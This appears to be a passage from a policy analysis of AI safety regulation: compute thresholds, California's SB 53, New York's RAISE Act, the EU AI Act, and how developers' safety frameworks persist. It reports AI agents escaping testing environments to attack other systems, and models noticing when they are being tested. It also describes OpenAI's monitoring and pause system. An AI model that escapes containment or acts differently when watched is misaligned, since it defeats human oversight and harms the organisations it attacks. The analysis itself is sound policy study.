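
The rules that governments wrote in the same years are a different test of lock-in, because changing a law usually takes a legislature, while the companies could rewrite their pledges alone. Two rule designs, the compute threshold and the duty to publish a safety framework, spread from one law to the next.

### A threshold that outlived its order

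President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), this threshold was temporary, and the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace it with a new definition. No replacement had taken effect when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

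By then, state senator Scott Wiener had used the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom objected, among other things, that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents as the milder successor to SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. The federal order and both California bills specify "integer or floating-point operations", so California almost certainly took the number from the order.

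Between January and September 2025, the number had no legal force in either place, but it remained in the drafts of a senator who was still trying to pass a bill. California probably adopted it because legislators had been arguing about it for well over a year and had no agreed alternative. The state can't have been matching a federal rule, because there no longer was one.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 1047 had used the same two tests. The final version of RAISE adopts California's definition of a covered model.

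The European Union adopted the same kind of rule as the American states but set the threshold ten times lower. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have extra duties in Europe and none under SB 53. The EU threshold is also less final than California's, because the European Commission can designate models below it as posing systemic risk based on their abilities.

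### Models that improve after pretraining

A compute threshold works best if training computation is a good predictor of what a model can do. When Biden signed his order, most of that computation went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of examples. Companies then used a little more to adjust the model's behaviour.

According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), OpenAI released o1 shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The model showed a different way to improve performance. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason through a problem before answering. It performed much better than other leading models in mathematics and programming, and improved further with more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models at programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan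 report disagreement over whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but they think the bill almost certainly would have missed o1-mini.

A simple fix for part of this problem is to count all training computation, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does. Ball and Ramakrishnan say pretraining once took up roughly 99% of training computation, and cite estimates that later stages had since grown to 10 or 20%. If a developer uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for pretraining and 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning, pretraining alone is under the American threshold, but the total of 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> is over it.

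The rest is harder to fix. Computation that a model uses while answering questions isn't training, so a model can become more capable with longer thinking time and never come closer to the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also list several things a legislator would have to decide about the count itself:

- whether it includes the computation used to generate artificial training data
- whether a developer whose training run crashes must count the repeated part twice
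- what counts as training if a model keeps learning after its release
- whether a model trained cheaply, thanks to a method that a larger model discovered, inherits the larger model's status

If two states answer these questions differently, one law could cover a model that the other exempts, even though both contain the number 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers would also have a reason to design their training runs to stay just below that number.

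Caputo went further, suggesting that pretraining might be near its limit because companies were running short of good training data, and that many more companies might then reach the frontier by other means. The EU's regulators, who he suspects were relying on being able to watch a few well-known companies, would lose track of who was at the frontier. Pretraining has not stalled since he wrote, but the case against the threshold still holds, because developers can make a model more dangerous in other ways.

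The threshold also covers too many models over time. SB 1047's supporters chose 10<sup>26</sup> as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Through what Mahoney and Thelen call drift, a fixed number comes to include ordinary models several generations behind the best ones as training runs grow. Regulators with few technical staff then have to spread their attention over all of them.

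### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to large AI developers as organisations. A company would be covered if, for example, its annual spending on AI research or computing exceeded a set amount. They compare this with the regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change faster than legislators can describe them. This approach would let a regulator examine matters that have little to do with any one model, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets or whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

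California and New York now define a large developer by revenue as well as computation. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that a committee added an annual revenue test of $100 million to SB 53's definition to avoid overburdening small start-ups. The final law sets the test at $500 million. New York defined a large developer by computation alone until it amended RAISE to use the same $500 million test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

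However, both states kept the compute threshold, so a developer's revenue matters only after the developer has passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The choice between revenue and research spending as a measure also affects which companies are covered. The developers in this table are invented.

| Developer | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | Must publish a framework under SB 53? | Covered by a $1 billion spending test? |
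|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established leader | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $10 billion | $8 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient rival | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | No | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $20 million | $1.2 billion | No | Yes |
| Cheap follower | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $900 million | $300 million | Yes | No |

The start-up would still have some duties in California, where any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. But it could raise billions from investors and train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a safety framework until it started selling something.

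A spending test would catch that company and miss the follower that spends little. California's legislators acknowledged this kind of gap in SB 53's findings, where they wrote that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

So the proposal to regulate companies has changed the template without displacing it. Legislators added a second test to the first, which Mahoney and Thelen call layering. *AI Worker Protection*, a proposed California ballot measure, has the same mixture, listing 10<sup>26</sup> operations alongside tests of a company's size.

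### From company policy to legal duty

The safety framework travelled in the opposite direction, from companies to governments. Developers had published or promised frameworks before any legislature required them.

SB 1047 would have combined the framework with stricter requirements. Developers would have had to submit plans for testing their models and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state attorney general could have sued them for damages if they failed.

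SB 53 kept the document but left out that duty of care. According to the legislature's summary, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The requirement to implement it lets the state enforce a company's own promises. A developer that skips a promised test has to explain itself to the public under a voluntary framework, but under SB 53 it may also have to pay a penalty.

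SB 53 protects the existence of frameworks much better than their content, because the developer still decides what to promise. If it loosens its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it is then bound by the looser version. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law required it to have one.

New York's bill originally required large developers to have "safety and security protocols", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law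 instead follows California's text closely and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Unlike California's law, it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules.

The EU's version is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" that sets out how they will assess and reduce systemic risks. They give the framework to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it helps to deal with the risks.

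| Text | What the developer must do | Who decides whether its safeguards are good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Submit a safety plan and take reasonable care | Ultimately a court |
| SB 53 | Write, implement and publish a framework | Mostly the developer |
| RAISE, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Mostly the developer, under rules a state agency can add to |
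| EU Code of Practice | Adopt a framework and give it to the AI Office | The developer, subject to the AI Office's supervision |

The California and EU documents have similar names and parts but different readers. California relies on publication, which lets journalists, researchers and competitors compare a company's conduct with its framework. The EU relies more on a regulator that sees the whole document. A company can write one text for both, but it may be willing to include less in a public version.

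Newsom wanted other states to copy SB 53, which he called a blueprint when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It has worked as one. Illinois has since joined California and New York in passing laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Those laws contain less than their sponsors first proposed. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, and the Assembly's later analysis lists their removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. This is some of the best evidence so far for Callander's view that incumbents shape the rules, but it provides little evidence about whether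 the template is now hard to change.

### Where the laws stand

In early December 2026 the main rules stood as follows.

| Rule | Models or developers covered | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, presumed to pose systemic risk | The duties have applied since August 2025 |
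| SB 1047 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training cost | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with a framework duty above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE | The same tests as SB 53 | Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for AI built into regulated products. It did not propose postponing the Act's duties on general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who break them.

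The federal government threatens the American state laws. After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, Trump pursued a similar aim by executive order. His order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). California's laws are among the targets of a Justice Department task force, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). But a president can't repeal a state law. He needs a court to strike it down or Congress to override it. Congress is considering several AI bills but hasn't passed an override.

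### California's change of course

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' systems. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

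Newsom had just signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Neither requires developers to be audited, though under SB 813 a past audit is relevant if someone later sues the developer.

He went further on 18 September. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to the law:

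- Large frontier developers would have independent auditors working inside their laboratories.
- Independent organisations would verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies must file.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", which auditors would test regularly.
- Companies would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lost control of a model.

Two of these had been in SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. The September order called only for a study of whether these requirements were feasible and likely to work, and did not impose either one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

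*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations of an 85-page report published on 18 November. Some of these recommendations go beyond anything in SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Baseline standards set by the state |
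| Independent testing | Yearly audits from 2026 | None | Compulsory during training, development and release |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut a model down | None | Verified shutdown plans, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| AI that develops AI | No limit | No limit | The state can cap it |

The last row concerns recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. A cap on it would let the state restrict how a company conducts research, a much deeper intervention than asking the company to publish a document.

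None of this is law yet. On 1 December, Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on the report and that he would issue an order the following week so agencies could start preparing (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom would like a special session, which would let the laws take effect at once. The decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who calls the report "a starting point that I will build on" and says he wants independent verification and "real shutdown authority" in law.

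### Building on the template or leaving it

Most of the September proposals add to SB 53. Auditors would verify the safety frameworks that the law already requires, and a wider definition of incidents would extend its existing reporting duty. Even the plan for auditors inside laboratories would apply to "large frontier developers", a category that SB 53 defines by 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue. If legislators adopted only these proposals, California would have a stricter version of the same law.

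The November recommendations would have the state, rather than the company, set the standard a company must meet. Under SB 53, a company sets its own standard and the state checks that the company has published and followed it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) uses its title phrase for that approach and says it trusts companies to design suitable safeguards because they hold much of the expertise. If the state set the standard, a company's framework might look almost the same, with the same headings, but it would describe how the company complies instead of determining what it owes the public.

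The compute threshold could lose its role in a similar way. The governor's summary describes baseline standards for "all AI developers". Taken literally, these would apply even to developers that never come near 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Legislators may well restore a threshold in the bills when they have to decide who can afford to comply.

Rejected alternatives to the early rules are being considered again, which counts against lock-in even though the legislature hasn't voted. Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024, but less than two years later he was seeking advice on one, and his elected successor supports it. Independent audits have also come back after failing twice, once when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and again when legislators cut them from SB 53. These developments are stronger evidence against lock-in than a senator reintroducing a bill would be.

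This counts for less than it might, because SB 1047 passed both chambers in 2024 and failed because of one man's decision, so its main ideas were never far from becoming law. The pressure was also far greater in 2026. AI systems escaping and attacking other companies had been a prediction in 2024, but by September 2026 it had happened more than once. A defender of Pierson could therefore say that a large shock had overwhelmed the mechanisms.

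*Trust but Verify* contains something close to a prediction, though it came out in November 2026. Singer and colleagues expect California's early choices, such as which companies to cover and how much detail to require in frameworks, to be the basis for its management of AI risks "for years to come". They also hope SB 53 will produce evidence for stronger laws later. Both could happen if the legislature keeps SB 53's definitions and reporting system and attaches heavier duties to them. That would not be lock-in if it kept the old parts simply because they were useful for the new purpose.

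The account based on industry power does no better. Callander's argument implies that stricter rules should become harder to propose as the companies grow, and these companies grew enormously between 2024 and 2026. Moses writes that AI laboratories tend to oppose giving governments the power to shut models down, yet he expects some version of that power to pass. But the industry was divided by then, as Callander had hoped, with some of its leaders asking for a slowdown. The episode is therefore a poor test of what a united industry could have stopped.

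The federal moratorium has also returned in a weaker form. Trump's order is an attempt to get much of what the Senate refused, but it relies on lawsuits and a later president can revoke it. Strict control of frontier models and a block on state laws, the two rejected options that seemed worth watching, were both back within about two years of their defeat.

### Are statutes simply hard to repeal?

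The difficulty of repeal explains the survival of laws more simply than any of the four mechanisms. Repealing a statute takes a majority in each chamber and a governor's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Lawyers call this kind of deliberate or built-in protection legal entrenchment. If it is all that keeps SB 53 in place, increasing returns do not explain the law's survival.

The history of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold gives this explanation some support. Trump ended the federal threshold by revoking Biden's executive order, but he has not been able to end California's the same way. Any new president can revoke an executive order, and Biden's was less than fifteen months old when an opponent took office.

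The federal executive order and the California statute used the same compute threshold, critics made the same objections to it, and developers had had little time to build anything around either version. The two differed in how many people had to agree to remove the threshold. So a rule's legal form probably matters more to its short-term survival than any of the mechanisms Arthur described.

However, entrenchment can't explain how the number got into SB 53, because difficulty of repeal preserves a rule only after someone has enacted it. A veto and a revocation had left the number with no legal protection, and legislators still chose it again. They may have copied it because agreeing on a new number was hard, or because later states wanted to match an earlier one.

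State laws are also easier to change than the explanation suggests. Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 and signed its amendments on 27 March 2026, nine months before the law was due to take effect. In that time, New York replaced its definition of a large developer and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The governor and legislature had already agreed on the revision, and the procedure was no great obstacle once they wanted a change.

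California offers a fairer test in 2027. A bill to strengthen SB 53 must pass the same chambers as a bill to repeal it, and needs a two-thirds vote only to take effect immediately. If the legislature passes major amendments in the law's second year, procedure wasn't what had kept the original text in place. If the amendments fail despite the support of the governor and most legislators, entrenchment will look like the better explanation.

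The two compute thresholds will remain worth comparing because one is easier to change than the other. California's can change only if the legislature passes another law, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency redefine the covered models from 2027. In Europe, the Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without reopening the whole Act, unless the Parliament or the member states object. If legal entrenchment is what keeps the thresholds in place, the European one should change first as models outgrow it. If both are still there in several years, long after most experts have stopped defending them, something besides the difficulty of repeal must be keeping the European one in place.

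## Setup costs and learning: whether past investment holds companies to early rules

A rule can last without legal protection if the people who follow it have invested so much in it that they would rather not start again. Two of Arthur's mechanisms, setup costs and learning effects, work this way. Neither depends on what other companies do, so one can look for both inside a single developer.

### Building costs and running costs

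Setup costs include only money that a company spends once. They exclude the yearly cost of running a safeguard, which gives the company a continuing reason to stop using it.

A company that drops a pledge and puts nothing in its place has nothing new to build, so setup costs don't stand in its way. They do make a finished safeguard a better bargain than one that exists only on paper. A company will keep a finished safeguard if

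> benefit per year > running cost per year,

but it will build a new one only if

> benefit per year × years of use > building cost + (running cost per year × years of use).

Suppose a hypothetical safeguard costs a company $20 million to build and $6 million a year to run. It is worth $10 million a year to the company and will be useful for four years.

| Safeguard | Benefit | Cost still to come: building | Cost still to come: running | Net benefit | Decision |
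|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already built | 40 | 0 | 24 | 16 | Keep |
| Only promised | 40 | 20 | 24 | −4 | Drop |
| Already built, running cost doubles | 40 | 0 | 48 | −8 | Drop |
| Only promised, cheap to build | 40 | 5 | 24 | 11 | Build |

The first two safeguards differ only in that the company has already paid for one of them. This difference creates the setup-cost effect, which a large enough running cost cancels.

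### What compliance costs

There appears to be no official or academic estimate of the cost of complying with SB 53 or the EU's final Code of Practice. The nearest substitute is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimated compliance costs under the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under consideration.

The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months to test a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in computation. It then added the paperwork and an outside evaluation, which it assumed the model would fail the first time.

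| Cost per model | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of total investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

Most of these costs recur with every model. The exception is probably the quality management system, which costs about €330,000, since a developer could presumably reuse it for its next model. By the same estimate, building a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations took about €2 billion, so the one-off part is roughly 0.017% of the investment. No frontier developer would put up with a rule it disliked just to avoid paying that again.

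The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and low estimates helped its case. It also left out the cost of delaying a release and of anything developers were already doing. The final Code may well cost more, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that its safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". But developers have to repeat the Code's risk assessment before each major release, so much of the extra expense would be a running cost. Even if the one-off cost were €33 million, a hundred times the estimate, it would be less than 2% of the investment in the model.

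Rules that mainly require paperwork differ in that most of the work comes at the start. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* cites the official estimate that risk assessments under California's privacy law take 120 hours in the first year and 18 to 36 hours a year after that. If the first year includes a normal year's work, the one-off part is 84 to 102 hours. AEI suspects that the official figures are too low, but its own come from asking chatbots. Writing a first safety framework for SB 53 surely takes longer than a privacy assessment, but it would have to take far longer for the prospect of writing another to keep a company from changing course.

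### The price of watching a model

Safeguards that operate while a model is running cost far more than paperwork. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computation it monitors. Detectors that need little computation check every token, or fragment of text, that a model produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computation and alert staff to a likely serious breach. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

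Constantin describes this as "a fifth of the machine", which is too high. The 20% applies only to the inference (the computation a model uses to produce its output) that OpenAI monitors. If monitored inference made up 30% of a company's computing, monitoring would add 6% to the total.

A company that spent $5 billion a year on computing would pay $300 million a year for the monitoring, about two hundred times The Future Society's figure for the largest model, and would save that amount by stopping. California's fines would offset little of that saving, because SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The main reason to keep paying for monitoring is the danger of another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

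OpenAI also had a large one-off cost after that break-in, when it rebuilt the systems it uses to train and test models. It isolated untrusted code, cut riskier work off from the internet and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit. Staff reviewed each paused project to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no figure.

OpenAI's secure research systems are probably the largest setup cost in the record so far, but they don't tie the company to its Preparedness Framework. Setup costs hold a company to a rule only if the investment would lose its value under a different one, and these systems would be just as useful under a rewritten framework or a new state law.

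Running costs can also fall. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's filters for dangerous requests increased computing costs by 23.7% and made its Claude models refuse harmless questions slightly more often. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that greatly reduces both problems and is harder to get around. Pierson would count this as a learning effect, because he expects experience with a system to lead to improvements in it. Lower costs make the filters easier to keep, but the savings would be the same under another company's framework or a government's rule.

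### What Anthropic built and what it only promised

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it kept the ASL-3 protections it had already built but dropped several requirements it had not yet had to meet, including security against state-level thieves. Setup costs seem to explain this well.

The ASL-3 protections took a lot of work. Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy pressured them to. Engineers then had to fit the filters into live products and keep them fast and cheap, while other staff handled customer complaints and requests for exemptions. Partners who offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. To protect the models from theft, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a very large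 file.

The best evidence for setup costs in Anthropic's case comes from Karnofsky. He is "pretty uncertain" whether the filters deserved all this effort, yet he led the work on the new policy, which keeps the protections whatever competitors do. Someone can doubt that an investment was worth making and still want to keep the result, because once it is built they only have to keep it running.

A rival explanation is that the promised safeguards were much more expensive, or not yet possible. Company leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect those models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic, by contrast, describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable.

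Anthropic supports its case with RAND's statement that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible". But Anthropic had promised to meet Level 4, so this doesn't show that the promise was impossible to keep. Karnofsky's judgement is more relevant, though he had wanted to change the policy for about a year.

The two explanations are hard to separate because companies usually build the easiest safeguards first. Finished safeguards will therefore tend to be cheaper than unfinished ones, whether or not past spending affects anyone's decision.

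Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to match what it could build, excluding sophisticated insiders shortly before the standard took effect. According to Karnofsky, some people had believed the standard was meant to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which he thought unrealistic in the time available. A company that reduces its promises to fit the measures it has built will always appear to keep those measures.

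The affirmative case on automated AI research fits neither explanation well. It would have been mainly a written argument, much like the sabotage report that Anthropic had just published. The company had therefore already done much of the setup work, and writing the document can't have been very expensive. Anthropic kept writing reports of this kind but dropped its duty to show that the risk was acceptable. The consequence of failing to show this, possibly a pause, was the expensive part.

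The rewrite as a whole also suggests that setup costs were a minor obstacle. Anthropic took on new work when it promised Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Karnofsky wishes the change had come much faster. He describes resistance from people who treated the old policy as a "sacred cow" and objected to Anthropic going back on its word. Nobody seems to have objected to the expense of new procedures.

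Comparing Anthropic with a newcomer would give a cleaner test. Both would face the same technical difficulties and similar running costs, but only Anthropic would have already paid for its filters. If capable newcomers regularly decided that such filters weren't worth building while Anthropic kept its own, setup costs would be the likely reason. Without such a comparison, the pattern only weakly supports the mechanism.

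Past investment may influence legislators more than companies. Karnofsky has found in policy discussions that it is much easier to get regulators to require something developers already do than something nobody does yet. In his experience, policymakers care a lot about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry down. A safeguard that one company has built is therefore a better candidate for a legal requirement than one it has only promised. This fits SB 53, which requires developers to publish frameworks but does not require them to pause.

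### Skills that carry over to the next rule

Under the early frameworks, companies had to learn how to test models for dangerous abilities and how to turn the results into an argument about risk. Anthropic admitted that some of its tests in the first year left out basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts at a task and counting the best one. It then began tracking such gaps.

A tester who knows how to get the best performance out of a model can use that skill under any rule that requires testing. Experience in writing reports seems to carry over in the same way. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public to show that it met the ASL-3 standard, and the Risk Reports of 2026 grew out of that exercise. Williams and Freund note that these reports contain broadly the same information as those that SB 53 and the EU Code require.

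The laws resemble each other too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that state and international rules mostly share the same core duties, including assessing risks, reducing them and disclosing a safety plan. In its comparison of frontier AI regulations, METR notes that New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours and more detailed frameworks than SB 53, but considers the two laws too similar to discuss separately.

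Suppose a company's first risk report takes 1,000 hours, and with practice the company gets this down to 400. A new rule then replaces the old one. If 80% of the improvement carries over, the first report under the new rule takes 520 hours.

| | Hours for a report under the old rule | Hours for the first report under the new rule | Hours lost by moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing carries over | 400 | 1,000 | 600 |
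| 80% carries over | 400 | 520 | 120 |
| Everything carries over | 400 | 400 | 0 |

A company in the middle row still loses 120 hours by moving to the new rule, so a small learning effect remains. But practice under the early rule has cut the time needed to adopt the new one from 1,000 hours to 520. When most skill carries over, learning therefore prepares people for change, which is the reverse of what Pierson's account predicts.

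Some knowledge is useful only under one rule. For example, Anthropic's staff had learned to interpret the boundaries between its safety levels, and that knowledge lost most of its value when the company abolished the levels. Pierson repeats North's observation that people will invest in becoming good pirates if institutions reward piracy. A policy under which a bad test result can force a pause similarly rewards people who are good at explaining bad results away. Karnofsky felt this pressure, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions of this kind. If anyone at the company did acquire that skill, it did not keep the old policy in place.

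Skilled people also change employers. According to the contributor notes in *Trust but Verify*, the report on implementing SB 53, by November 2026 one of its writers had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers was at OpenAI. All three could presumably use what they knew about SB 53 in their new jobs. Because a company can't count on keeping such skills, they give it little reason to keep a rule.

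Auditing is the least developed of the new skills. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argues wider outside review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. In 2023 The Future Society found that academics and non-profits did most outside evaluations, so it could infer little from their prices about what evaluations would cost in a mature market.

Auditors could nevertheless become attached to the first rules they work under. Checking whether a company has followed its own framework mostly requires careful reading and good records, while judging whether a model meets a state safety standard requires technical expertise in that model's abilities. If California spends several years building an auditing profession around the first task, the auditors will have invested in it and may resist a move to the second. They would have a stronger reason than developers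 to defend the original rule, because checking compliance with it would be their main business.

### Tests that go out of date

Skills can bind people to a rule only while those skills remain useful, and tests of AI models lose their value quickly. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests the company can run quickly and easily. These tests can no longer show that a model is safe, but passing them isn't strong evidence that it is dangerous either.

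Anthropic has supported a larger trial involving laboratory work to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. If a trial takes a year and a developer releases a new model every three months, the results describe a model four releases old. Karnofsky says that nine months after activating the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high.

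Tests of autonomous work have had similar problems. Anthropic's original policy named placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy, which its staff replaced within about a year. The company's decisions about the threshold for automated research also came to depend on more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

Another difficulty is that a model may behave well only during a test if it can tell the test from ordinary use. In the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes said that someone was probably testing it. Testers who had become good at inventing artificial scenarios now also had to make them convincing.

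When tests become obsolete, setup costs do less to hold a company to its early rules, and so do learning effects. Suppose a developer must spend 4 on new tests because its models pass all the old ones. Changing its framework as well would add 1 for new documents, bringing the total to 5. The developer must spend 4 even if it keeps the framework, so the switching cost is only 1. Replacing a rule therefore adds less cost when the tests need replacing anyway. OpenAI announced its rewrite at such a time, when a framework written mostly in December 2023 no longer suited the systems it was building, as Constantin reports.

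General skill in designing tests lasts longer than any particular test, but it is also the skill that carries over most easily to a different rule, so it does little to hold a company to the current one.

### Two testing institutes with new names

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. Both later changed their institute's name and priorities. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, focusing more on crime and national security and not on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Trump administration wanted it to support American industry and examine foreign models as well as look for security risks.

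The two institutes continued much of the same work after they were renamed. In 2024 they jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, including its biological and hacking abilities. In September 2025 the renamed American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which again covered hacking and resistance to misuse. The British institute continued to develop Inspect, the testing software it had released in 2024.

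Testing expertise therefore seems to have survived the change of mandate, at least partly. A test of hacking ability is useful both to a government that fears a catastrophe and to one worried about Chinese competition. But a learning effect should have meant that the institutes' skills protected their original mandates, and they did not.

Setup costs may help explain why the institutes survived. The Trump administration discarded Biden's executive order but kept the American institute. Hiring a new team of testers elsewhere would have been slow, and the existing team could do much of what the new government wanted. It is unclear how many of the original testers stayed, and the institute probably lost some expertise when its first director left in February 2025, before it was renamed.

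### Can learning bind organisations that are still learning?

Learning effects have probably done very little so far to hold frontier developers to their early rules. Developers have gained skills from following those rules, but most of these skills carry over to other rules and the rest go out of date quickly.

Both properties limit how far the effect can grow. Suppose a year's practice is worth 10 units to a company, but only 2 of those units depend on the current rule, and half the value of past practice disappears each year. After the first year the company has 2 units of rule-specific skill. After the second it has 3, and after the third 3.5. The total approaches a ceiling:

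> skill added each year ÷ share lost each year = 2 ÷ ½ = 4.

If only a tenth disappeared each year, the ceiling would be 20. When past investment becomes obsolete quickly, the rule is barely harder to leave in its tenth year than in its third.

One could object that people learn fastest at the beginning, so a new team might become attached to its first method within months. This is fair for organisations whose skills are still forming, and it applies best to routines that involve many departments. At Anthropic, staff learned whom to consult before changing a filter and knew that they would have to explain the change in the next safeguards report. Such habits take time to build and don't become obsolete with each new model. But when Anthropic replaced the policy, it kept the officer who coordinates this work and continued to publish reports, so even these routines survived.

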